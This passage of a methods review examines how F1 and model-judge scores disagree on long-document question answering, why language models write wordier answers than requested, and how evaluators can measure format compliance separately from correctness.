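| GPT-5 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
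| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.8 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 44.2 | 65.8 | 53.9 |

Full context scores higher than retrieval for every model under the judge and for four of the five under F1. For Sonnet 4.5, retrieval scores 1.5 points higher under F1, but that is less than the value of one question, so the difference may not be meaningful. In a larger test with 150 answerable questions, full context scored higher under both metrics for all three open-weight models.

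The size of the lead depended on the metric. For GPT-5.5, it was 2.5 points under F1 and 13.2 under the judge. For GPT-5, it was slightly larger under F1 than under the judge. The paper attributes the generally larger gap under the judge to Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which tended to add details to yes-or-no answers, lowering their scores under F1 but not under the judge.

The order is less consistent once the 12 unanswerable questions are included. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.5, a retrieval version then ranks first by F1, while full context ranks first by the judge's scores. The likely reason is that models declined to answer more often in the retrieval setting, because the search had missed the relevant paragraph. A correct "unanswerable" earns full marks under either metric, but correct answers to the other questions score lower under F1 than under the judge. Refusals therefore count for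 more in an F1 average, which favours systems that decline more often.

Format was probably a smaller problem in this experiment than in ZeroSCROLLS. The prompt specified a structured reply, with one field for the answer and another for the numbers of the supporting lines, and gave the single word "John" as a sample answer. This makes a model less likely to surround its answer with an explanation.

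A second case is *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on counting, sorting and comparing details of scientific articles. One task is to find the highest number of authors on any article in a collection of up to a million tokens. A database query produces each reference answer, typically a number, a name or a title. The main results use exact match, and the paper reports similar trends under F1.

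GPT-4.1 scored 21.1 on the shortest inputs, compared with 61.0 for the best model, o4-mini. Exact match and F1 both penalise surplus words, so agreement between them can't show how much of that gap comes from format. Li and colleagues examined 60 questions that every model had failed and found that GPT-4.1 broke the format far more often than the others. Some of those answers also had the wrong content, such as a list of authors where the question asked for the number of authors.

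### When the order survives

An F1 ranking is most reliable when it compares two settings using the same model and the same kind of prompt, as in the comparison of full context with retrieval. The model's habits then affect both scores about equally. Wordiness narrows the gap between the scores but, by the formula in the previous section, does not reverse it. The ranking can become unreliable if one setting leads the model to write more or to decline to answer more often, as happened with the unanswerable questions.

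Comparisons between models are riskier, but not always wrong. In the full-context setting, F1 and the judge rank the five models above in nearly the same order. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash swap places, and their judge scores differ by half a mark on one question. These models probably differed much less in how closely they followed the format than Claude and GPT-4 did on NarrativeQA.

When two systems have close scores, chance alone can change which one ranks higher. On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh replaced the probability updates in Nous with a simple rule that keeps the newest value. F1 fell from 36.77 to 36.27, while the judge's score rose from 69.62 to 72.46. Neither change is large enough to show that one version is better.

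When F1 and a judge rank models differently, that doesn't prove F1 is wrong. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* warns that a lenient judge prompt can reverse the order of methods on conversation questions. The case against F1 was stronger in ZeroSCROLLS because people had read the answers and separately counted how many were in the requested format.

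## Why models ignore the requested format

Even models that can write a two-word answer often write a full sentence when the prompt asks for a phrase, as GPT-4 did on NarrativeQA. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may apply to the same model. Most of the evidence is indirect, because outsiders rarely have two versions of a model that differ only in the suspected cause.

### Training that rewards full answers

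Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The developers then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores more highly. If people tend to choose fuller replies, the chat model learns to write them.

Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, blame training on human preferences for the wordy answers they got on SQuAD 2.0. Their prompt told each model to answer as concisely as possible and to write only "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. The Llama models still added polite phrases and sometimes explained why a question had no answer. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction closely enough that its answers needed no cleaning. Since OpenAI also trains its chat models on human preferences, such training can't be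 the whole explanation. The prompt may have contributed, because it also told the models to think step by step.

According to *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), Prasann Singhal and others found in 2023 that optimising for length was a significant part of what preference training does. But more recent reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school maths problems. One built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, favoured length, choosing correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was long. The other four were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was long. People may still prefer longer replies to other kinds of question.

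*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measured needless length in chat models' replies to prompts that call for a short answer. It found a slight increase over time (a correlation of 0.21), with large differences between models. It points to preference training as a likely cause. But such prompts need not include a format instruction, so these results mostly concern models' default behavior. Preference training explains long default replies better than it explains why a model ignores an explicit request to answer with a phrase.

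### Formats learned by habit

A model may also break a format because its training data contained a similar one much more often. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on long-document and reasoning questions under 21 format rules, and a program checked whether each response had the right form. One rule requires the final answer to be in curly brackets after the LaTeX command for a box, a common convention in mathematical training data. A variant replaces the curly brackets with square ones.

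GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct both followed the usual rule, which asks for curly brackets, every time. They followed the variant, which asks for square brackets, only 53% and 73% of the time. Only the brackets changed, so harder questions can't explain the drop. The paper concludes that models memorise particular formats in training instead of learning to follow format instructions. However, it did not examine the training data, and a model might also produce curly brackets because it treats the square ones as a typing error.

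The same process could explain why models add extra words. A chat model has produced far more full sentences than bare phrases, so a request for a phrase goes against its habit. FireBench did not test this directly, since its document questions come from multiple-choice tests. But the short answers of the fine-tuned models in *SCROLLS* are a good example of habit producing the format the evaluator wants.

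As of late 2025, newer models had not solved the problem. GPT-4.1 had the best overall format score, 86.9%, while the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 62% and 64%.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems whose results can be checked. They solve more problems than ordinary chat models but can be worse at following a format.

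*Metric Calculating Benchmark* (Moon, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy separately from format. Models had to calculate text-matching scores, including ROUGE-L, by following written steps averaging more than 5,000 characters. The instructions also specified a label for the final result. A program checked whether the result was within 5% of the true value and whether the response contained the label.

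| Model | Correct result (%) | Label present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on a reasoning model's output | 37.3 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.1 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on a reasoning model's output | 39.6 | 79.2 |

Each reasoning model was 11 to 22 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart but left out the label more often, by 12 to 43 points. QwQ-32B, the most accurate model in the test, included the label less often than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

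Some of these failures may be unfinished responses. When the texts to compare consisted of emoji, QwQ-32B included the label only 22.7% of the time and was right 18.5% of the time. On the other kinds of text, its accuracy was also only slightly below the rate at which it included the label. This would happen if the model often failed to reach an answer but was nearly always right when it did. Moon and colleagues describe responses that keep repeating a phrase, though their example comes from a different model.

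FireBench compared three pairs of models, and in each pair the reasoning version scored lower on format. The difference was 26 points for Qwen3 235B but only 2 for Kimi K2 and 1 for GPT-5.1, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model much worse at following formats.

### Long inputs

In ZeroSCROLLS the format instruction comes first, and a novel of tens of thousands of words may follow it. A model could plausibly lose track of an instruction that far back. An, Gong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in *L-Eval* by splitting 85 questions by whether their input was below or above 4,000 tokens. They counted "invalid outputs", in which a model seemed lost in the text and did not follow the instruction.

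Invalid outputs rose sharply above 4,000 tokens for a version of Llama 2 that its developers had adapted to read 16,000 tokens, but they remained rare above and below that length for the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2's original limit was 4,000 tokens, so the rise may reflect a weakness in how the developers extended it rather than a general effect of length. An invalid output also deserves a low score under any metric, unlike a correct answer written as a full sentence.

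The position of an instruction can matter in short prompts too. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave five models writing tasks with up to 20 requirements each. Compliance depended on the type of requirement, the number of requirements and each one's place in the list. Some models complied more often with requirements near the beginning or the end. The prompts averaged 222 words, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle an instruction at the far end of a book.

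### Long answers as a sign of uncertainty

Zhang, Das and Zhang propose that models write more when they are unsure of the answer. They call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to human hesitation. To study it, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models from six families on five datasets:

- Qasper
- NarrativeQA
- a mixture of three datasets from the suite by Bai and colleagues, including MuSiQue
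- Natural Questions, with the answer in the middle of 30 documents
- MMLU, an exam-style test, with its answer options turned into hints

The test used only questions whose reference answer had at most three words, and it excluded yes-or-no questions. The prompt repeated the format instruction in several ways, asking for a concise answer, a single phrase and not a sentence, and three words, with no explanation and no repetition of the question. Any answer over three words counted as verbose.

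Every model gave some answers that went over the limit on every dataset. On Qasper, the share of verbose answers ranged from 13.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 68.5% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o went over the limit on 50.4% of the NarrativeQA questions but only 15.0% of the MMLU questions, yet the abstract presents the 50.4% as a general figure for GPT-4. Some of the averages are also wrong. For example, the 74.2% average for Mistral 7B is higher than any of the five rates it is meant to combine.

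The rates do not rise steadily with input length. Of the seven models that could read at least 16,000 tokens, six were verbose more often on NarrativeQA than on Qasper, whose inputs are much shorter. But on the mixed dataset, whose inputs are more than twice as long as Qasper's, five of the seven were verbose less often than on Qasper.

Zhang and colleagues then read verbose answers from six combinations of model and dataset and sorted them into five types:

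| Type | Question | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has run the quickest 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
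| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur in […]? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

The most common type of verbose answer depended on the model and the dataset. Gemini 1.5 Flash most often repeated the question on MMLU (68% of the answers examined) and most often listed several answers on Qasper (48%). The researchers classified only verbose answers that missed at least part of the reference answer, so these types don't describe answers that were correct but wordy.

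The examples are also very short. Two have three words or fewer, so the count apparently included commas and quotation marks. The usual F1 code deletes punctuation, so some of this study's "verbose" answers would not lose points for their length.

### How often long answers are wrong

The study compares verbose and concise answers by recall. Extra words cannot lower recall, and they give an answer more chances to include the right word. If verbose answers still have lower recall, their content is probably worse.

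Verbose answers have lower recall on all five datasets, averaged over the 14 models. The published version of the study, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), replaced the three-word rule with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which labelled each answer as verbose or concise. Its labels matched human ones in 93 of 100 cases. The table gives average recall under both methods.

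| Dataset | Concise, three-word rule | Verbose, three-word rule | Concise, model's label | Verbose, model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 62.8 | 42.4 | 57.8 | 44.3 |
| Mixed dataset | 50.5 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 42.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 54.6 | 45.3 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| MMLU | 65.8 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |

Under the second method, the gap falls from 20 points to 13 on Qasper and from 9 to 4 on NarrativeQA. One NarrativeQA row in the published version looks faulty because it gives Gemini 1.5 Flash a recall of about 2, but leaving it out barely changes the gap. The labelling model also saw the reference answer, which might have made it more likely to call wrong answers verbose.

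Two further tests support a link between uncertainty and ignoring the format. For four models, Zhang and colleagues found that statistical measures of uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, most steeply at around three tokens. They also examined the probabilities Llama 3 8B assigned to possible first tokens. For a question about average sentence length, whose reference answer was 15.5, the model assigned 48% to "Average", 29% to a quotation mark and 18% to "15". It then wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When it correctly gave a sample size of 34,432, it had assigned 98% to "34".

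On this account, no single answer stands out, so the model chooses a safe first word and then needs more words to complete the phrase. The examples fit this explanation, but there are only six. The spread-out probabilities may also reflect different ways to begin an answer, such as "Average" or a quotation mark, as much as doubt about the number.

The extra words seldom rescue an answer. When the researchers cut Llama 3 8B's verbose Qasper answers to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9 to 43.1. (The main results give 54.6 for the same model's verbose answers, so this was probably a separate run.)

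### Does length cause the errors?

Writing at length might lead a model into error, or hard questions might produce answers that are both long and wrong. For questions about documents, the second explanation seems more likely because it fits both the link with uncertainty and a pattern in the NarrativeQA results.

A model that has not received the relevant passage is likely to answer incorrectly, and it may hedge or list guesses. Zhang and colleagues shortened each document to fit the model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Nine of the models had windows of 32,000 tokens or less and received only part of a typical NarrativeQA story. Their average recall gap on that dataset was 11.6 points. The other five had windows of at least 128,000 tokens, which could fit most stories whole, and their average gap was 5.3 points. On Qasper, where nearly every model received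 the whole paper, the two groups had similar gaps of 19.6 and 21.6 points. With so few models, this pattern is only suggestive.

The study tried to rule out differences between questions by combining the answers of all 14 models. The recall gap was still 16.2 points on Qasper and 6.4 on NarrativeQA. But it is unclear from the description whether the study compared long and short answers to the same question. If it only pooled the answers, hard questions would still contribute more answers that were both long and wrong.

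An experiment that changes response length but keeps the questions the same is more informative. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When a new prompt limited response length, the large models' accuracy on those 115 problems rose by 26 points. Hakim concludes that long responses had introduced errors.

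This is hard to accept because the problems were selected for the large models' poor performance on them, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. The models were also set to always give the same response to the same prompt, so repeating the original prompt would reproduce the failures, while almost any new prompt would correct some of them. Limiting the length did not help the large models catch up on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage and the closest of Hakim's datasets to a document task. The small models' lead grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

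The link between length and error also reverses for some models. In the 2024 results, verbose answers had higher recall than concise ones in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Four of the seven were on NarrativeQA, from three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest reversals were about nine points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA and Claude 3 Haiku on the mixed dataset. With a few hundred answers each, chance could just about explain gaps of this size. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a particular model's long answers are worse without checking.

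### What the link means for correcting scores

The choice of remedy depends on why long answers are wrong more often on average. If hard questions cause both the length and the errors, a stricter prompt will mostly turn long wrong answers into short wrong ones. The cause doesn't matter for correcting a score afterwards, because some of the F1 that a wordy model loses reflects real errors either way.

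A correction that treats format and correctness as independent therefore raises scores too much. If an evaluator scored only the answers in the requested format and assumed the rest were equally good, the 14 models' average recall on Qasper would be 62.8, but the true average over all answers is 55.7. On NarrativeQA, the estimate would be 39.0 instead of 34.9.

The previous section's estimate of GPT-4's accuracy has the same flaw. It used 36%, the share of all GPT-4's answers that followed the requested format, as the share for its correct answers. If GPT-4's concise answers were correct more often than its long ones, in the ratio of 39.0 to 29.7, then about 42% of its correct answers followed the format. With the first set of values in that section, this lowers GPT-4's estimated accuracy from 46% to 42%. Claude's estimate stays at about 30%, so GPT-4 still leads, but by less.

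## Measuring format compliance separately from correctness

Long answers are wrong more often than short ones, so an evaluator can't just add back the marks that a model lost for its format. The evaluator needs to measure correctness and format separately, preferably on the same answers. The easiest checks use only answers already stored, and the most informative one requires people to read a sample.

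### Word counts, precision and recall

An evaluator can check for a possible format problem by comparing the word counts of the answers and their references. If the references have a median of three words and the answers a median of 14, the extra words are probably lowering the model's score. The evaluator should look at the spread as well as the median.

Word counts don't show whether the long answers are correct, or even whether length caused their low scores. *RecMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system for long conversations, gives an example in which the reference is "16 March, 2023" and the model answers "Gina opened her online clothing store on 2023-03-16". The answer is five words longer than the reference, but its F1 is 0 because the usual scoring code turns the date into "20230316", which matches no word in the reference. The F1 would still be 0 if the model had answered only "2023-03-16".

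Precision and recall separate the two problems. In an example from Shiono and colleagues, the reference is "positive" and the answer is "the movie review is positive", which gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. High recall with low precision suggests extra words, whereas both are 0 in the date example.

The same figures give an upper limit on the damage. Deleting every unmatched word from an answer would raise its precision to 1 and its F1 to

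2 × recall / (1 + recall)

Surplus words can have lowered the score by at most the difference between this value and the actual F1, which is 0.6 for the film review and 0 for the date. The average difference over a benchmark overstates the loss because removing words can also raise the scores of wrong answers. The false answer "her nephew" would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 if only "her" remained. A wrong answer can also have high recall, as "the review is not positive" does with a recall of 1.

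F1 alone is no better as a measure of format compliance. Shiono and colleagues use it to measure how well models follow instructions. Their tests sometimes swap the labels, so that a model should call a positive review "negative". A model that answers "positive" for that review scores 0 whether it ignored the swap or followed it but misread the review as negative.

### Scoring the same answers a second way

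Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, distinguish between rescoring stored answers and generating new ones. When the answers stay the same, any change in the score must come from the scoring method. In their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% on the same responses when only the beginning of each response had to match.

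A gap between two metrics reflects more than format compliance, because a lenient model judge also accepts synonyms and some wrong answers.

The evaluator should also rescore every answer from every model. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition maths questions. Under rule-based scoring, DeepSeek was 7.9 points behind Qwen. Three model judges then re-marked answers that had failed, and DeepSeek moved 6.9 points ahead. However, the re-marking covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failed answers and only 24 of Qwen's 77.

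Yang and Hou therefore don't attribute the reversal to the change of scorer alone. The unequal coverage probably matters less than it seems, because 49 of the 53 Qwen answers that the judges didn't grade had reached the output limit without a final answer. Accepting the other four would have raised Qwen's score by less than a point. More generally, re-marking only failed answers misses any wrong answers that the first metric counted as correct.

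### Running a sample again under a stricter prompt

If a model scores higher after a firmer instruction to answer briefly, it was probably losing marks for format. But the new prompt may also have changed the content of its answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, separated the two effects by combining two prompts with two parsers, which are programs that find the final answer in a response. They tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 512 school maths problems. The strict parser required the answer in a fixed form on the last line, while the tolerant one could take the last number in the response.

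| Accuracy (%) | Original prompt | Prompt with a format line added |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| Tolerant parser | 85.7 | 85.0 |

The format line raises the model's maths score by seven points under the strict parser, but the tolerant parser shows that the model was already solving the additional problems. On the original responses, the tolerant parser recovered 43 correct answers and lost none.

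Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. In an earlier trial with 64 problems, the format line changed a quarter of the final answers and cut the average response from 269 tokens to 207. Evaluators should compare average scores over a reasonably large sample and not assume that each new answer is the old one shortened.

Asking for a format can also make a model less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer maths, science and logic questions in formats such as JSON, a structured data format. The request alone lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 7 points in each of the six open-weight models, but did not lower it in three recent closed models. The effect may be smaller for document questions that ask for a short phrase, which is a simpler format than JSON.

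A score that doesn't rise after a prompt change is therefore hard to interpret. The format may not have mattered, the model may have ignored the new prompt too, or a loss of accuracy may have cancelled the gain from better format compliance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends trying out prompts on different questions from those used for the final results. Otherwise, the evaluator may choose a prompt that happens to suit the test questions.

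### Responses without a readable answer

Many scoring programs look for the answer in a marked place, such as after the words "Final answer". Evaluators should report how often the program found no answer and how they counted those cases. Berriche and colleagues describe a task on which the program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, both correct. The benchmark's code left the other 998 out of the total and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. With a standard setup and a language model to find the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

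The reasons for missing answers matter as well. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) gives a useful breakdown of 1,440 responses to a task that required models to describe scenes in JSON:

| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 897 | 62% |
| Invalid, but a program could repair it by fixed rules | 269 | 19% |
| Unreadable for other reasons | 121 | 8% |
| Cut off at the output limit | 72 | 5% |
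| Failed request to the model's server | 81 | 6% |

The last two rows may be poor measures of how well a model follows instructions. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the evaluation code limited responses to five tokens. The service required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. Raising the limit to 16 brought the score to 81.4%.

Even when the program finds an answer in nearly every response, the metric may penalise extra words. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models, partly on questions about short passages. Gemma-3 27B almost always marked its final answer as requested, but its score on the short-passage questions was 28.7 points below its accuracy as rated by a model judge, often because the marked answer was too wordy to match the reference. Llama-3 1B lost 23.9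 points on the same questions, 18.1 of them because answers were missing or misplaced. Reporting only the share of unreadable responses would have shown most of Llama's problem but missed Gemma's.

### Labelling correctness and format by hand

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of answers and label each one separately for whether its content is right, whatever its format, and whether it follows the requested format. The second label doesn't require the reference answer. The labelers need a written rule before they start, especially if the prompt says "if possible". The rule should also cover refusals in the model's own words.

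Each answer needs both a correctness label and a format label. In ZeroSCROLLS, Shaham and colleagues reported separate totals for correctness and format, which don't show how many answers were both correct and in the requested format. The invented counts below show this overlap for 200 answers from one model.

| | Requested format | Other format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 52 | 68 | 120 |
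| **Wrong** | 19 | 61 | 80 |
| **Total** | 71 | 129 | 200 |

The model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly (60%), follows the requested format on 71 (35.5%), and does both on 52 (26%). The first two figures don't determine the third, because 120 correct and 71 compliant answers could overlap on anywhere from 0 to 71 questions.

In the table, 52 of the 120 correct answers (43%) have the requested format. This proportion is the *k* in the earlier formula for a benchmark average. Of the 71 answers in the requested format, 52 (73%) are correct, compared with 53% of the others. An evaluator who discarded every answer in the wrong format would report an accuracy of 73% instead of 60%.

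A sample of 200 still leaves considerable uncertainty. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 71 compliant answers in 200, *p* is 0.355 and the margin is 6.6 points, so the true share is probably between 29% and 42%. The margin for *k* is larger, about 9 points, because only the 120 correct answers count. Halving either margin would take four times as many answers. These margins cover only sampling error, not mistakes by the people labelling the answers.

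Where labelling every response by hand is too expensive, a program or model judge can label the rest. The International Network recommends checking these automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends reading failed responses, since formatting errors may not show up in the averages.

### When training teaches the answer format

Without separate measurements, a researcher can mistake learning a format for learning a skill. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, fine-tuned three small Qwen3.5 models on 353 worked examples of reasoning tasks, such as identifying logical fallacies. The examples ended with a line beginning "ANSWER:". The original scoring program looked for that line in 167 of the 200 test tasks, and a model judge marked the rest. Strozzi later had the judge mark all 200.

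| Model size | Original scoring, before | Original scoring, after | Judge only, before | Judge only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 62.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| 2 billion | 68.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| 4 billion | 0.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |

Under the original scoring, the largest model got 0 of 200 tasks right before training, while the two smaller ones got more than 60% right. Strozzi read some of the largest model's responses and found that it often reasoned correctly but did not reliably write the answer line. Training then seemed to add 83.5 points. Under the judge's scoring, the gain was 7 points, much closer to the smaller models' gains. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could account for much of these smaller gains.

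The missing line can't fully explain the score of zero, because the judge had already graded 33 of the tasks without requiring that line. Something else probably went wrong on those tasks. The judge's 85.0 also comes from a new set of responses, not from rescoring the answers that got zero.

Strozzi rescored existing responses from the trained models and from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been trained on the answer line. When the prompt included step-by-step instructions for each skill, the trained 2-billion-parameter model scored 82.5 and Haiku 80.0 under the original scoring. Under the judge's scoring, Haiku led 98.5 to 91.5.

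A similar problem could affect long-document tasks. After fine-tuning on NarrativeQA, a model's F1 could rise just because its answers were shorter, even if it understood novels no better. To separate changes in format from changes in comprehension, a researcher needs to score the model before and after training with a metric that ignores format.

### Comparing a model with its own short-input score

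Evaluators can also look at how much a model's score falls as its input gets longer. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, built tasks for this by mixing a relevant article with unrelated ones up to a chosen length. A model's base ability, *B*, is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. If its score at a longer length is *S*, then

LongScore = (*S* − *B*) / *B*

Qwen2.5-14B had the highest average score of four models on the longer inputs (40.7), but its score had fallen 31.1% from its base. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36.3, but its score had fallen the least, by 17.4%.

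Yang and colleagues designed LongScore to remove differences in general ability, but the division also removes some format effects. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on short inputs and 60% on long ones. These invented cases show what different format penalties would do:

| Format penalty | Short-input score | Long-input score | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | −25% |
| Half the marks at both lengths | 40 | 30 | −25% |
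| 20 points at both lengths | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| 50% of the marks on short inputs, 60% on long | 40 | 24 | −40% |

A formatting penalty cancels out of LongScore only if it removes the same proportion of the score at every length. F1 roughly meets this condition if the model is equally wordy at every length, because the extra words lower the score of each correct answer by about the same proportion. If the model becomes wordier on long inputs, the extra loss lowers LongScore as if the model had understood less. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed, so an evaluator should measure compliance at each length before relying on the correction.

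Dividing by a low score also magnifies chance differences. A two-point error is 2.5% of a base score of 80 but 10% of a base score of 20. Yang and colleagues warn that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is weak, and a heavy format penalty makes the base score low even for a capable model. Their benchmark largely avoids the format problem by using a language model to score answers and summaries, so the warning mainly concerns anyone who applies the same formula to F1 scores.

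### Whether the wrong format should lose marks

Measuring format and correctness separately doesn't settle whether a correct answer in the wrong format deserves full credit. One view is that a user who asks for a phrase needs one, so a sentence is a worse answer. Format matters even more when a program receives the output. Lee and colleagues point out that software can't recover from a badly formed response, and a model that puts the right date in a sentence may be useless for filling in a database.

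Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, by contrast, argue that format compliance should not affect scores for reading comprehension, though they call it an important ability in its own right. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks was intended to test format compliance, so their standard setup ignores superficial differences in form.

For long-document tasks, the second view is stronger. Researchers mostly asked for short answers because they were easy to collect and score, not because anyone needed the answer as a phrase. The usual metric, F1, is also a poor fit for the first view. A program that accepts only a phrase can't use a 6-word sentence or a 30-word one, but F1 scores the shorter one higher.

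A badly formed right answer may also be better for a program than a well-formed wrong one. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), a study of small models that turn customers' orders into structured commands, separates errors that a program would act on from outputs that it can't read. The program can retry an unreadable output or pass it to a person, but it carries out a well-formed mistake. In the two-by-two table above, 19 of the 200 answers are well-formed but wrong.

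Researchers may choose a format rule simply to match earlier work. *RecMem* limits LoCoMo answers to fewer than five words because earlier papers used a limit. It drops the limit on LongMemEval to avoid penalising valid longer answers.

The problem extends well beyond long documents. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks to see whether they measured what they were supposed to. They found that 21.1% required structured formats such as JSON for at least some answers, and 8.6% required them for all. They counted answers of a few words separately, and 38.5% of the benchmarks used these at least in part, so the 21.1% leaves out many tests like NarrativeQA. The most common metric was exact match, which 81.3% used for at least some scores. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only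 moderately.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately, allowing retries so that a model with the right content can correct its format, and checking any program or model that extracts the answers. For a long-document benchmark, a separate format test could ask for a phrase about a single paragraph that every model understands. Failures on this test would mostly be format errors, although a model might behave differently after reading a whole novel.

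Retries need a fixed rule too. If the evaluator asks again only when the format is wrong, a wordy model gets a second chance to correct its content, while a concise model doesn't. Keeping the first response and labelling both attempts for correctness would show how often the content changed.

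## Prompts that secure the requested format

The most direct way to deal with surplus words is to stop the model from writing them. Asking for "a single phrase" often fails, so evaluators have tried prompts that specify the answer's length or include examples of good answers.

### Stating the length of the reference answer

An and colleagues add a length instruction to each prompt, asking for an answer with as many words as the reference answer. If the annotator's summary of a professor's opinions has 50 words, the prompt asks for a 50-word summary.

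The table shows the effect on NarrativeQA and on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Each cell gives the result without the instruction and then with it. "Extra words" is how many more words the answers have than the references, on average. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ties count as half a win. GPT-4 had the reference but not the document.

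| Dataset | Model | Extra words | F1 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Claude-100k | 135 → 1 | 9.84 → 57.76 | 56.2 → 51.0 |
| | ChatGLM2-32k | 3 → −1 | 31.45 → 37.94 | 33.7 → 33.7 |
| | LongChat 7B | 105 → 37 | 8.83 → 20.21 | 32.3 → 35.0 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 90 → 6 | 8.29 → 35.43 | 39.0 → 41.1 |
| NarrativeQA | Claude-100k | 127 → 0 | 10.39 → 19.09 | 69.0 → 57.8 |
| | ChatGLM2-32k | 74 → −2 | 12.24 → 14.00 | 34.7 → 34.5 |
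| | LongChat 7B | 83 → 40 | 8.36 → 15.17 | 31.8 → 43.4 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 130 → 14 | 7.20 → 13.48 | 30.7 → 45.1 |

On Natural Questions, ChatGLM2 wrote short answers even without the length instruction. Its F1 score was 22 points higher than Claude's without the instruction and 20 points lower with it. The judge gave Claude the higher win rate under both prompts, so ChatGLM2's original F1 lead was probably due to answer length. The instruction also reversed the two models' order on NarrativeQA.

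Claude's F1 on NarrativeQA reached only 19 even when its answers had the right average length. Most of the remaining shortfall must come from wrong content, different wording, or individual answers that were too long or too short.

### Agreement with human ratings

To check whether the instruction made the metrics more accurate, An and colleagues had seven models answer 85 questions about 12 documents, once with the instruction and once without. Three doctoral students who study long-context models rated every answer from 1 to 5. The study then compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by average human rating, using Kendall's tau:

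tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a tau of 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

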